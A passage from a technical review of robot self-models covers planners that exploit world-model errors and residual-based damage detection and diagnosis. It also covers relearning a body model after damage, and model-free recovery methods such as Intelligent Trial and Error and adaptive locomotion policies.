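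Easy tasks also hide a model's errors. Both Panda models passed the pick-and-place trials described in the previous section, but one put the ball down an average of 3.21 mm from its goal and the other 19.16 mm. The most informative trials for judging a self-model are open-loop and measure how far the arm misses targets spread over the whole workspace.

### When the search finds the model's mistakes

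A pose can have a small predicted error because it puts the hand on the target or because the model is wrong about that pose. A search that compares more poses has more chances to find one whose error the model underestimates. More searching can therefore increase the actual error while reducing the predicted error.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this in world models, networks that predict how a scene will change when a robot or other agent acts. These models cover the surroundings as well as the body, and the tests were run in simulators. In one task, an agent had to go through a door between two rooms. The planner used the model to predict the outcomes of 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with outcomes closest to the goal, drew new sequences similar to those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every round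 to see whether it worked.

On 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. These failures were hard to detect from the model's predictions, because the predicted outcomes of failed plans looked about as good as those of successful ones. The problem varied in severity across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved earlier, and in the other six on 8% or less.

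Gradient searches can have the same problem. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured how much farther from the goal an executed plan ended than the model had predicted. In a simulated maze, this gap grew as the gradient search went on, but stayed close to zero for the sampling planner that Tian and colleagues later tested. Consistent with this, Tian and colleagues found no problem on the same maze task that the sampling planner solved and then lost.

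There are partial remedies. A robot can carry out only the first few actions of a plan, observe the result, and plan again. Agrawal and colleagues also retrained the model on inputs they had slightly altered to make its predictions worse. Gradient planning then matched or beat the sampling planner in a tenth of the time. Tian and colleagues left the world model unchanged and trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states. When they penalised plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones, the success rate on the two-room task rose from 39% to 76%.

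There is less evidence for models of the body alone. Chen and colleagues had two networks for the position of the four-joint arm's end effector, one built on the whole-body model and one trained from scratch. When they planned with these networks, the difference in accuracy grew from less than threefold to nearly tenfold. The search may have favoured poses where the weaker network was wrong, but that network also did badly on targets far from its training data, which could explain the whole increase. A search is probably less able to exploit errors in an explicit model, because a misplaced axis causes similar errors in neighbouring poses, while a network's errors can vary irregularly.

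### Weight, balance and contact

A plan can get the position of every body part right and still fail because the model leaves out forces. Suppose the two-link arm works upright instead of over a tabletop and holds a 1 kg weight. In the example pose, the weight is 26 cm to the side of the shoulder, and the shoulder motor needs a torque of about 2.6 newton metres to hold it, ignoring the arm's own weight. With the arm stretched out horizontally, the motor needs 4.9 newton metres. A motor with a limit of 4 newton metres can hold the first pose but not the second, and a purely geometric model cannot predict this. It also cannot predict whether an object will slip out of the gripper or how hard the hand will press on a table.

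Loads can also change the shape of a flexible robot. For such robots, Hu and colleagues propose adding measurements of joint torque or motor current to their model in future work.

Chen and colleagues used the humanoid's self-model to copy a person's poses from a video, adjusting all 29 joints to move the hands, feet and other parts towards their target positions. Over 50 poses, the mean distance from the targets was 36.1 mm, or 2.7% of the robot's height. But the robot needed external support to keep its balance throughout, because the model contains no information about gravity or the contact between feet and floor.

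A geometric model can be enough for slow walking if the gait keeps the robot stable. Chen and Tan's simulated four-legged robot completed four crawling cycles under gravity, moved forward about 250 mm, and never tilted by more than 1.1°. The self-model supplied the joint angles for placing the feet, and the simulator supplied the masses and friction. With the less accurate axes and the same gait, the robot travelled less far and tilted more in all 16 tested combinations of friction and motor strength. A model that includes physics can still predict movement inaccurately. The starfish robot's simulated skeleton included physics, but its gaits covered different distances on the real floor than predicted.

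## Detecting damage, diagnosing it and relearning the body

A robot that plans with a self-model can check the model after every movement by comparing the predicted result with the measured one. Engineers call the difference the residual. Even an intact robot has residuals, because its model and sensors are slightly inaccurate, but these residuals stay within a normal range. When a part breaks, or somebody attaches a new one, the residual usually rises above that range.

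Chen and colleagues divided their four-joint arm's response to damage into three steps. In detection, the robot finds that the residual has risen. In diagnosis, it looks for a changed body, or a set of joint angles, that would explain the new measurements. In relearning, it collects new data and updates its model.

### One measurement, several explanations

Suppose the two-link arm can measure only the distance from its base to its tip. With both joints commanded to 0°, the arm should be straight and the model predicts 50 cm, but the sensor measures 42 cm. If the residual is normally a few millimetres, 8 cm is a sign that something has changed.

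The second link may have broken off at 12 cm, since 30 + 12 = 42. But the elbow motor may also have jammed with the joint bent. The distance r depends on the elbow angle b:

r² = 30² + 20² + 2 × 30 × 20 × cos b

For r = 42, this gives an elbow angle of about 67°. Repeating the measurement or turning the shoulder does not distinguish the two explanations, because the distance would be 42 cm under both. The robot has to command a different elbow angle, such as 90°. A short link would then put the tip √(30² + 12²) = 32.3 cm from the base, while a jammed elbow would leave it at 42 cm. The starfish robot also chose movements that would distinguish between competing explanations.

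Other explanations are possible. The first link may be the short one, the distance sensor may read too low, or the elbow's encoder may have slipped. The motor turns the joint until the encoder shows the commanded angle, so an encoder that is off by 67° leaves the joint 67° from that angle.

| Explanation | Elbow commanded to 0° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 50 cm | 36.1 cm | 10 cm |
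| Second link shortened to 12 cm | 42 cm | 32.3 cm | 18 cm |
| Elbow stuck at 67° | 42 cm | 42 cm | 42 cm |
| First link shortened to 22 cm | 42 cm | 29.7 cm | 2 cm |
| Distance sensor reads 16% too low | 42 cm | 30.3 cm | 8.4 cm |
| Elbow encoder off by 67° | 42 cm | 13.9 or 49.1 cm | 28.9 cm |

At 90°, a short first link and a faulty distance sensor produce readings only 0.6 cm apart, so the robot may have to fold its elbow completely to tell them apart. The diagnosis can also be wrong if the list of candidates omits the real fault. Suppose the distance sensor is faulty, but the program checks only for a short second link, which predicts 32.3 cm at 90°, and a stuck elbow, which predicts 42 cm. The robot measures 30.3 cm, so the program selects the short link and relearns an incorrect model of the body. The only sign of the error is the 2 cm difference between the measurement and the short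 link's prediction.

### Where to set the alarm

*Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) sets two requirements for the alarm threshold. The residual must stay below it when there is no fault, whatever the commands, disturbances and noise, and must rise above it when a fault is large enough. Smaller faults may go undetected, and lowering the threshold to catch them causes more false alarms.

One way to choose the threshold is to record residuals while the robot is healthy and calculate their average and spread. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) does this with Chebyshev's inequality, which puts an upper limit on the probability of a false alarm. For a single residual, at most 1/k² of the values lie k or more standard deviations from the average, whatever the shape of the distribution. To keep false alarms to 1%, k has to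 be 10. If the two-link arm's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the threshold is then 5 cm, and the robot would miss a link that had lost 3 cm. If the residuals follow a bell curve, 2.6 standard deviations are enough, and a threshold of 1.3 cm would catch the same damage. The 5 cm threshold still keeps false alarms to 1% if the residuals don't follow a bell curve.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate could mean 360 false alarms an hour for a robot that takes ten measurements a second. Designers can reduce them by requiring the residual to stay high for some time before the robot raises an alarm.

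In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025) used such a rule on a six-legged robot with a single cheap motion sensor on its body. Every tenth of a second, a program takes the last half second of readings, about half a step cycle, and measures the fluctuation in roll and in pitch by subtracting the lowest angle from the highest. Both stay below 5° when the robot is healthy. If the fluctuation exceeds 5° for 2 seconds, the program reports damage.

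In a 32-second recording, the robot lost the use of two legs after 19 seconds, and the program detected the damage. The pitch stayed below 2°, so a program that measured only pitch would have missed it. One recording is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. The rule also uses a fixed limit rather than a prediction from a self-model, and an intact robot on rough ground might also tilt by more than 5°.

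Chen and colleagues compared the model's error on a new scan of the arm with its error on an older scan at the same joint angles. A constant fault in the cameras affects both errors, so it should largely cancel out. After each change to the arm, the new error was clearly larger, but they did not give a threshold or count false alarms on an intact arm.

### Faulty sensors and changed floors

A high residual means the prediction and the measurement disagree, but the body may be undamaged. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes locating a fault as significantly more difficult than detecting one.

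If a robot has spare sensors, it can compute several residuals, each of which leaves out one sensor or motor. In *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016), a fault affects every residual except those that leave out the faulty part. If only the residual without the left camera stays normal, the left camera is probably faulty. The two-link arm cannot use this method because it has only one distance sensor, and leaving that out would leave nothing to compare. Farghdani and colleagues excluded sensor faults from their study.

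A jammed motor can also look like an obstacle. When Hu and colleagues recorded the silhouettes of their four-joint arm, a program assumed a collision and stopped any joint that had not come within 0.5° of its target after one second. A jammed joint would have triggered the same response.

The floor often complicates damage detection in walking robots. Hu and colleagues tested damage detection on their legged robot with a first-person camera. The robot's self-model uses five camera pictures and the next 12 motor commands to predict how the body will shift and turn. A second network uses seven pictures taken during the step, but not the motor commands, to estimate how the body actually moved, a method called visual odometry. The residual is the difference between the predicted and estimated motion.

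A slippery floor could produce a residual much like that of a short leg, since in both cases the body moves less than the model predicts. Hu and colleagues had the intact robot walk across a carpet littered with slippery paper, and it kept walking steadily. They used this trial to score its walking and do not report whether the residual would have set off an alarm. To tell the two causes apart, a robot could try walking somewhere else, where a residual caused by a broken leg should persist.

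### Searching for a body that fits

After detecting damage, Farghdani and colleagues' program searches for a body that would walk the way the damaged robot did. It describes each body with 18 digits, one for each of the three links in each of the six legs. A digit is 1 if the link is present and 0 if it is missing. When a link is missing, all the links beyond it are missing too, so each leg can have zero to three links, which leaves 4⁶ = 4,096 possible bodies.

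The program starts with ten random bodies and simulates five seconds of walking for each. It compares the simulated roll, pitch and turning angles with the recorded ones, keeps the better half, and replaces the others with mixed and randomly altered versions. After 20 rounds, which take about ten minutes, it chooses the best match. Farghdani and colleagues used only a recording of the six-legged robot trying to walk normally. They avoided exploratory movements like the starfish robot's to prevent further damage.

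The diagnosis was correct in 16 of 18 tests. With two damaged legs, the program found the right pair, out of 15 possible pairs, in all 14 tests. With one damaged leg, it was right in two of four tests, and in the other two it reported damage to both the damaged leg and a healthy one. The robot walks on alternating groups of three legs, so losing one leg from a group affects the body in much the same way as losing two, but less strongly. Slipping made the two cases harder to tell apart because it reduced the turning that distinguishes them.

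"Correct" here means the program identified the damaged legs. It often got the number of missing links wrong, and in three of the eight damage scenarios it reported a leg that was entirely out of action as missing only its last link. The links are so light that the motion sensor can hardly register one that does not touch the ground. Farghdani and colleagues acknowledge that noise, delays and slippery ground can make a wrong body model fit the recording better than the right one. They filter out fast vibrations and align the timing of the two signals to reduce this risk. The program still identified both damaged legs on a 7° slope covered with sand and rocks.

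### Inferring the joint angles

Chen and colleagues used a single network for the whole body's shape, with no list of links to switch off. They kept the old network and searched for the joint angles at which its predicted shape best matched a new scan of the arm. The search tried many random sets of angles because calculating gradients over the whole scan needed too much memory. They then compared the inferred angles with the commanded ones.

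In one trial, the researchers unplugged the data cable of the second motor from the end of the arm, which left its joint at 90°. The search inferred an angle of about 90° for this joint whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. In the other trial, they attached a 3D-printed plastic stick to the end effector. The inferred angles closely matched the commands but the error was high, so the program attributed the error to a change of shape.

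On the two-link arm, the method uses the link lengths from before the damage to convert each measured distance into an elbow angle. A stuck elbow gives 67° for both commands, 0° and 90°. A shortened second link gives 67° for the first command and 102° for the second, so the angles neither match the commands nor stay constant. One scan can show that an angle is wrong, but it takes at least two commands to tell a stuck joint from an offset one. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that one scan is enough to detect and identify the damage.

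The diagnosis also depends on the assumption that either a motor has failed or the shape has changed, but not both. Chen and colleagues leave combinations and more complex changes to future work. Even a bent link alone could be misdiagnosed. If the two-link arm's second link bends by 20° right at the elbow, the arm looks exactly as if the elbow had turned 20° too far, so the program would wrongly report a motor failure.

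Chen and colleagues show four examples, two of each kind of change, all diagnosed correctly. Guessing between the two kinds would get all four right about once in 16 tries. The inferred angle of about 90° is much stronger evidence, because a random guess would rarely come that close to the true angle.

Diagnosis can be simpler when the model has a separate entry for each part. *Characteristics, Management, and Utilization of Muscles in Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (2026) describes humanoids that move their joints with artificial muscles and learn how muscle lengths and tensions relate to joint angles. When a muscle tears, the program detects it from the prediction error and masks that muscle in the model. The robot can then continue with the others because several muscles serve the same joint.

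### Learning the changed body

After a correct diagnosis, the two-link arm's program only has to change the second link's length from 20 to 12 cm, or fix b at 67° if the elbow has jammed. With a jammed elbow, the corrected model is accurate again, but the arm can only move its tip round a circle of radius 42 cm. An accurate model of a badly damaged body may not be enough to get the old job done. (Some robots skip the diagnosis and try out movements until one works.)

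A network has to learn from new recordings, but it can start from its old weights. Chen and colleagues continued training their network on scans of the changed arm, and it needed 50 scans to converge. This retraining took 8.13 minutes on average, compared with about a day for the original. Collecting the scans would add nearly 7 minutes, at about 8 seconds each. The original training used roughly 7,100 scans, so most of what the network had learned about the intact arm must still have been useful.

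Kwiatkowski and Lipson had already tried this on their arm in 2019. They replaced one part with a 3D-printed one that lengthened the arm and changed the gripper's angle. According to Evarts, the robot detected the change, collected new data through random movements, and retrained its self-model. It then resumed picking up and dropping objects "with little loss of performance". She does not give the success rate after the change or say how much new data the robot collected.

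Hu and colleagues simulated an overload by replacing the second link of their robot arm with a bent one. The old model's silhouettes no longer matched the camera's. They retrained the model with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 new samples, and the error fell as training went on. The smaller sets are more interesting because retraining with 10,000 samples saves no data, since the team used that many to train and validate the original model.

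Hu and colleagues gave the legged robot a right rear leg whose last link they had cut in half. With its old model, the robot veered right when it tried to walk straight. It then moved randomly for about 30 minutes and recorded 7,000 steps. Retraining reduced the model's prediction error, and the robot could walk forward again. The original training had used 100,000 simulated steps for each of four floor textures, so 7,000 real steps is modest, but half an hour is a long time to move on a damaged leg.

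The target values for this retraining came from the visual odometry, itself a network trained in simulation. If its estimates are wrong for a limping robot, the new self-model will learn the same errors, and its predictions will still match those estimates. The robot's return to walking forward is better evidence than such a match, because it does not depend on the odometry.

Relearning can also erase knowledge that is still correct. When researchers add a muscle to one of the musculoskeletal humanoids, they build a larger network and copy the old weights into it. The robot then makes random movements to learn the weights for the new muscle, while the training preserves the known relations between the old muscles and the joints. A copy of the old model is also worth keeping in case someone later replaces the broken part. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* proposes that a robot check every update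 before adopting it, and finds that existing safeguards mostly don't cover updates to the body.

### Preparing for damage in advance

Two projects from 2026 trained their models on damaged machines, so that a robot needs little or no new data when it is damaged later.

*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* studies soft actuators made from plastic lattice tubes that lengthen or shorten when a motor twists them. An architected material gets its main properties from its designed structure. The self-model predicts the forces and torques on a tube from how it has deformed. The lattice has 45 links that can be cut and nine places that can be melted, so a list of 54 ones and zeros describes the damage. The researchers did not have to test all of the roughly 26,000 combinations of one to three injuries, because the effects of separate injuries approximately add up.

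A network trained on about six hours of data, more than four of them from damaged tubes, predicts the forces for any damage on the list. Thirty typical damage states were selected from its outputs. When a tube is later damaged, a program computes the weighted mix of the 30 predictions that best reproduces 30 seconds of new measurements, without locating the cut. The computation takes another 7 seconds. In tests with cuts at different positions, this method reduced the average squared error by 87%.

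The researchers then built a wrist from six of these tubes and mounted it on a robot arm, which had to follow a curved surface using only the wrist's estimates of force. Before the damage, the wrist kept contact for 85% of the path. After the researchers burned one tube and cut another, it lost contact early and failed. With the adapted model, it again kept contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials. The equal scores do not show that the adapted model was as accurate as the one used before the damage, because the task requires only estimates that point in the right direction and rise and fall with the real forces.

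After damage, the method needs a reference for the forces, such as a force sensor or a known weight. It also applies to repairs, which can make a model wrong too. When the researchers cut five tubes and glued them back together, three became stiffer and two became softer.

In *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling*, Pokhrel, Datar and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid collecting data after a vehicle is damaged, since driving it can make the damage worse. Their model takes a description of the damage in words, such as a punctured front right tyre, along with the last two seconds of movement and the planned commands, and predicts the vehicle's movement over the next half second. They trained it in a simulator on vehicles with punctures, broken axles, broken suspensions and damage from falls.

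The model's mean squared error was 0.50, against 1.59 for a similar network trained only on healthy vehicles. Much of this gain cannot come from the description of damage, because the error on undamaged vehicles fell almost as steeply, from 1.38 to 0.45. When Pokhrel and colleagues gave the model wrong descriptions, its error rose by 4% to 29%. Describing a vehicle with a broken axle as undamaged, for example, raised the error from 0.28 to 0.29. They consider the increase significant, but it is small compared with the gap between the two networks. The model may be able to infer much of the damage from the last two seconds of movement.

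They also tested the model on a real one-tenth-scale car after removing a rear wheel or the foam from a front tyre. The model predicted most components of the movement better than the alternatives did, though its errors were larger than in simulation. In this approach, the robot does not diagnose its own damage. The damage descriptions used in training came from the simulator's record of broken parts, and a robot in use would need a separate monitoring system to supply them.

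### Why damage is a stronger test than new data

Recordings held out of training show the same body as the training recordings, usually with the same camera errors. But when experimenters damage the robot, they know how its old model is now wrong.

Researchers can check several things after damage. The old model's error should rise in poses that involve the damaged part. If the second link of a two-link arm breaks, predictions for the tip should fail while predictions for the elbow stay correct. The diagnosis should identify the right part, and relearning should change the model where the body changed and hardly anywhere else. A model that had only memorised pictures of the arm might do well on similar new pictures, but it would be unlikely to identify an unplugged motor.

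Damage can reveal an error that recordings from the same camera cannot. In the first section, a camera made every distance 10% too long, so the arm learned link lengths of 33 and 22 cm. If 8 cm of the second link breaks off, the relearned length is 13.2 cm, a loss of 8.8 cm according to the model. Measuring the broken piece with a ruler gives 8 cm, which exposes the error.

Recovery alone is weaker evidence that the original model was accurate. If a robot retrains on thousands of new samples and works again, its learning method can cope with a second body, but its first model could have been poor. A specific diagnosis, or recovery from only a few new samples, is stronger evidence about the original model. The test also needs a control, such as unscrewing a link and putting the same link back, to check that the robot doesn't report damage when nothing has changed.

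The damage in these trials was mostly mild and carefully staged. Researchers unplugged a cable, added a stick, or swapped in a printed part or a prepared leg. On the six-legged robot, they locked the links at angles that kept them out of the way instead of removing them, so the robot still carried their weight. The soft tubes had real cuts and burns, but mostly of kinds the researchers had prepared the model for. Several of the diagnostic programs only had to choose from a short list of faults that included the right one. An accident could bend a link, strip a gear and knock a camera out of position at the same time, but in all of these trials, the cameras and sensors that the robots needed to detect the damage or relearn their bodies kept working.

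## Recovering from damage without a model of the body

A damaged robot can often walk again without identifying what is broken. It tries different movements, measures how well each one works, and keeps the best. A blind search like this takes hundreds of trials, so faster methods prepare before the damage occurs, usually with a simulation of the intact robot.

### Keeping the old model and avoiding its mistakes

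T-Resilience, a method that Koos and colleagues proposed in 2013, keeps the model of the intact robot unchanged and learns which movements still turn out as that model predicts.

Suppose the two-link arm's elbow has jammed at 67°. Most of the old model's predictions for the tip are now wrong, but those for poses with the elbow near 67° are still right. A program that learns to prefer these poses can bring the tip to points 42 cm from the shoulder without identifying the jammed joint. If the second link has instead broken off at 12 cm, the tip is 8 cm from its predicted position in every pose, so there is no pose for the program to prefer. The method works only if some behaviour does not depend on the damaged part.

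Koos and colleagues used a six-legged robot with 18 motors and described each gait by 24 numbers. When the robot tries a gait for three seconds, the program compares the distance predicted by the model with the distance estimated from the robot's own camera. From these comparisons, it learns to use the pattern of foot contacts in the simulation to predict the difference for untested gaits. Gaits that rely on a missing leg then get a bad score without being tested on the robot.

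The search improves 100 gaits over 1,000 rounds of simulation. It favours gaits that go far in the model, have a small predicted difference, and are unlike the others. Every 40 rounds, the robot tries one gait picked at random. A run takes 25 physical tests and about 19 minutes, including 6.3 minutes of robot movement. The program picks the gait that goes furthest in the model among those with an acceptable predicted difference.

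The old model also protects against bad measurements. Koos and colleagues found that a simple local search, which alters the best gait so far and keeps any improvement, sometimes settled on gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance. T-Resilience avoided such gaits because the measured distance did not match the prediction.

### The comparison with self-modelling

Koos and colleagues compared T-Resilience with several methods, including a version of the starfish robot's self-modelling. The table gives the median distance, in centimetres, that the robot covered in three seconds, calculated from the differences they report. A negative number means the robot went backwards.

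| | Standard gait | T-Resilience | Local search, 20 minutes | Self-modelling, 25 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 | 76 | 31 | 4 |
| Middle leg without power | 26 | 61 | 28 | 19 |
| Front leg shortened | 25 | 45 | 27 | −29 |
| Hind leg missing | 0 | 30 | 28 | 0 |
| Middle leg missing | 15 | 65 | 23 | not tested |
| Middle and front legs missing | 10 | 45 | 35 | not tested |

Self-modelling did very poorly in this comparison, but the conditions were unfavourable to it. The program had to estimate 30 properties of the body (two lengths per leg, and whether each of the 18 motors worked) from an accelerometer at the robot's centre. It then searched for a gait using only the finished model, without T-Resilience's check for gaits that work only in simulation. On the intact robot, T-Resilience also started from a correct, hand-designed model, while self-modelling started from random ones.

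Koos and colleagues attribute the failures partly to wrong models and partly to the gap between simulation and reality. A fairer test would combine their check with the relearned model, which they suggest for future work. Self-modelling was also slow, at about 250 minutes a run, but nearly all of that was computing, and the robot moved for only 3.6 minutes, less than with T-Resilience. When the team stopped the modelling after 11 tests to make the running times similar, the method still found no working gait for the damaged robot.

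Each method had only five runs per condition. With the hind leg missing, T-Resilience was not significantly better than local search, probably because about half of its tests tipped the robot over and the program discarded them.

### A map of gaits prepared in advance

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) did most of the search before the damage occurred. They also used a six-legged robot with 18 motors, and their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, appeared in *Nature* in 2015.

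The preparation produces a map of different ways to walk. It sorts gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. With five levels for each of the six legs, the map has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A program picks a stored gait, alters it at random, and tests it in a simulation of the intact robot. If the new gait is faster than the one already in its cell, it replaces it. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on one computer, a map held roughly 13,000 gaits.

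Damage makes many of the map's speeds wrong. The robot tries a promising gait, measures its speed, and corrects the predictions for similar gaits. Ignoring measurement noise, the correction after testing a single gait t is

new prediction for gait x = map speed of x + k × (measured speed of t − map speed of t)

where k is close to 1 if x and t use the legs in similar ways and close to 0 if they do not. Suppose the map gives 0.30 m/s for a gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.05. A similar gait with a map speed of 0.28 and k = 0.8 drops to 0.08 m/s. A very different one with a map speed of 0.25 and k = 0.1 drops only to 0.225, so it is a better choice for the next trial.

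This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a search that keeps a prediction and an uncertainty for every candidate and favours candidates where either is high. The robot stops searching when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed predicted for any gait in the map.

Cully and colleagues tested four kinds of damage: a leg shortened by half, a leg without power, one missing leg and two missing legs. They made 40 runs for each, using eight separately built maps. The damaged robot walked at 0.03 to 0.05 m/s with its standard hand-designed gait, and at median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 m/s with the gaits found by the search. Adaptation took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials. The method also found faster gaits for the intact robot (0.32 m/s, compared with 0.24 m/s for the hand-designed gait), so some of its advantage does not come from adapting to damage.

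They also used the method on a flat arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The 14 damage conditions included a joint stuck at 45° and a joint permanently offset by 45°. The robot did not have to tell these faults apart. It usually got within 5 cm of the bin's centre in under 30 seconds and fewer than 10 trials.

The corrected map contains some information about the damage. After the robot lost its middle left leg, fast gaits remained mainly in the part of the map where that leg hardly touches the ground. A person could guess from this which leg was affected, but probably not whether it was missing, short or unpowered.

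The method also depends heavily on the map prepared beforehand. When Cully and colleagues ran Bayesian optimisation without the map, directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait, it found no gait that worked. The map came from a simulation of the intact body, so recovery still relies on a model of that body, though it needs no model of the damaged one.

### Nine trials without a map

*Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, October 2026) tested how well such a search works without a map. Its simulated soft robots were built from up to 25 square blocks, some of which stretched and shrank rhythmically to move the body. Damage froze 20% of these moving blocks. Each search method had nine trials and could adjust only the timing of the rhythms. If no trial improved on the old gait, the robot kept it.

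Zhang's main method also used Bayesian optimisation. Its first three trials changed the old gait by small, medium and large random amounts, and the method used the results to guide the other six. The final test used 75 bodies kept back for it, each with two versions of the damage. The method improved the worse of the two results for 69 bodies, by 0.506 m on average. Where damage had made the robot worse, the method recovered 66.3% of the total loss. Random search improved both versions for only 27 bodies.

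A second method that also models the results of earlier trials, a variant of an algorithm called TuRBO, did so for 55 bodies. The average difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance. Both did clearly better than the methods that don't model earlier results, which suggests that learning from each trial matters more than the details of the search.

Some of the "recovery" in this benchmark is ordinary improvement. One damaged robot travelled 34.6 block widths after the search, compared with 21.3 when it was intact, because its original gait was not the best available. The new gaits also strained the body slightly more in 50 of the 69 recoveries. Zhang did not test on hardware or compare the searches with a self-modelling method, so the benchmark ranks search methods against each other but does not show whether any of them beats relearning a model of the body.

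### Policies that adapt while walking

In the methods described so far, the robot stops to run trials. Another approach is to train a policy that adapts while the robot keeps moving. The policy is a network that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second, and its input includes a record of recent readings and commands. If a command to lift the left foot has had no effect for the last half second, the record shows it, and the network can learn in training to respond.

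Kumar and colleagues introduced rapid motor adaptation, an influential version for legged robots, in 2021. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as having two stages. The policy first learns in simulation with access to physical facts that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as the weight of its load. A second network then learns to estimate them from the recent record, and on the real robot the policy uses these estimates in place of the true values.

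Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) dropped the separate estimate in *LocoFormer*. They trained a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, with and without wheels, and never gave it a description of the body. The policy's memory can reach back about 18 seconds and is not reset by a fall. In simulation, they tested it on ten robot designs it had not been trained on and scored how far each robot got towards a goal, where 1 means it arrived. LocoFormer averaged 0.96, close to the 0.99 of policies trained for each robot separately. A policy that received the robot's kinematics but had a short memory scored 0.78.

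Real robots then had to cope with injuries:

| Change to the robot | Result |
|---|---|
| Knee locked on a four-legged robot | Tipped forwards, then walked on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds |
| Wheels locked while rolling | Switched to walking, and back to rolling after release |
| Stilts attached to the legs | Took a few unsteady steps, then walked steadily |
| Lower legs cut off | Stepped in place, then walked on the stumps after 7 to 8 seconds |
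| Standing on two legs without ankle motors | Fell on the first attempt, walked on the third |

The training robots did not include three-legged ones or ones with the lower legs cut off. But these are demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues do not say how often each attempt succeeded. (One of their captions also gives "tens of seconds" for the robot with cut legs.)

A year later, Li and colleagues returned to separate estimates. Their program uses 0.4 seconds of readings from a four-legged Unitree Go2 to estimate the range of each joint and the mass of the trunk, then gives these estimates to a policy that takes a description of the body as input. In simulation, this worked substantially better than a policy that mapped recent readings directly to motor commands. The real robot kept walking with one leg fully locked and with a 5 kg load, about a third of its own weight, while policies without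 adaptation failed.

The estimated numbers amount to a small explicit self-model that covers only the two kinds of change the program was trained to recognise. The policy in *PolyMorph* (2026) also receives both a summary of the robot's recent movement and features of its morphology.

### What recovered walking shows

A robot that walks again after an injury does not necessarily have an internal representation of the injury. The legged robot in the previous section veered right after its right rear leg was shortened. A controller that steers left whenever the robot drifts right would straighten its path. It would respond the same way to drift caused by a sloping floor, so its success would not be evidence of a model of the leg.

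Defenders of self-models reply that walking is only one task. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* concedes that methods that adapt the controller directly can do very well on a well-defined task, but they do not help a robot sense forces, which requires a model of how the body responds. A self-model can also be used with general methods for control and navigation. Cully and colleagues' map, by contrast, ranks gaits by forward speed, so a robot that also had to climb or carry things would need new performance measures and probably new maps.

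Critics answer that the model may not be worth building. Koos and colleagues cite a simulation study by two members of the starfish team that needed 600 to 1,500 tests to identify a body consistently, and early results suggesting that a humanoid would need thousands to identify just eight properties. Even a correct model can produce a gait that fails on the real floor. Cully and colleagues add that the sensors for self-diagnosis are expensive, and that a diagnosis is useless if it is wrong or if nobody has prepared a response to the fault.

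Whether relearning the body model is worthwhile depends on how many tasks the robot still has to do. In the previous section, an arm needed 50 scans to relearn its shape. If a search takes 8 trials per task, relearning uses fewer measurements once the robot has seven or more tasks. These figures come from different robots, so the threshold is only a rough illustration, but a robot with one task and a few minutes to recover has little reason to relearn its model.

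### Looking for a body model inside a policy

An adaptive policy might still contain an implicit self-model. LocoFormer has to distinguish a long leg from a short one, and it could store that information in its memory.

One way to look for a model of the body inside a network is to train a probe, a simple program that estimates a property of the body from the network's internal state. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a policy that flies many different four-rotor drones. A linear probe could read each drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the policy's memory very well, although nobody had trained the policy to report it. Liu and colleagues used no probe, but recorded LocoFormer's internal activity on four humanoid designs. The activity was similar at first but had formed a separate cluster for each design after 5 seconds. They interpret the clusters as internal models specific to each body.

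The evidence does not fully support that interpretation. Different bodies move differently, so any network that stores its recent sensor readings would probably form clusters too. In *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), the internal state also forms a cluster for each body, but the network receives a description of the body at every step, so the clusters may only reflect that description.

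Information that a probe can read may also have little to do with the robot's actions. *RecMorph* (2026) examined policies that control many bodies and pass information between the limbs. After this exchange, a probe identified the robot only 61% of the time, down from 84%, but the same internal features predicted the policy's actions much better than before.

A stronger test changes the internal state and watches the movement. Suppose a probe reads the length of the left lower leg as L = w · h + c, where h is the policy's internal state and w and c are the probe's fitted numbers. The smallest change that makes the probe read a length different by d is

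new h = h + d × w / ‖w‖²

An experimenter could make this change while an intact robot walks, so that the probe's estimate of the left leg's length is 5 cm too short. If the policy uses this information as a leg length, the robot should start to move like a robot with a short left leg, perhaps by stretching that leg further. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. The experimenter may have to repeat the change at every step, because new sensor readings from the intact leg would tend to undo it.

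*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) provides a measure that would suit this test. The measure is how far an internal change moves a robot's path towards a reference path, as a fraction of the distance between the two paths. If the foot normally rises 6 cm, rises 10 cm in a robot with a short leg, and rises 8 cm after the change, the score is 0.5.

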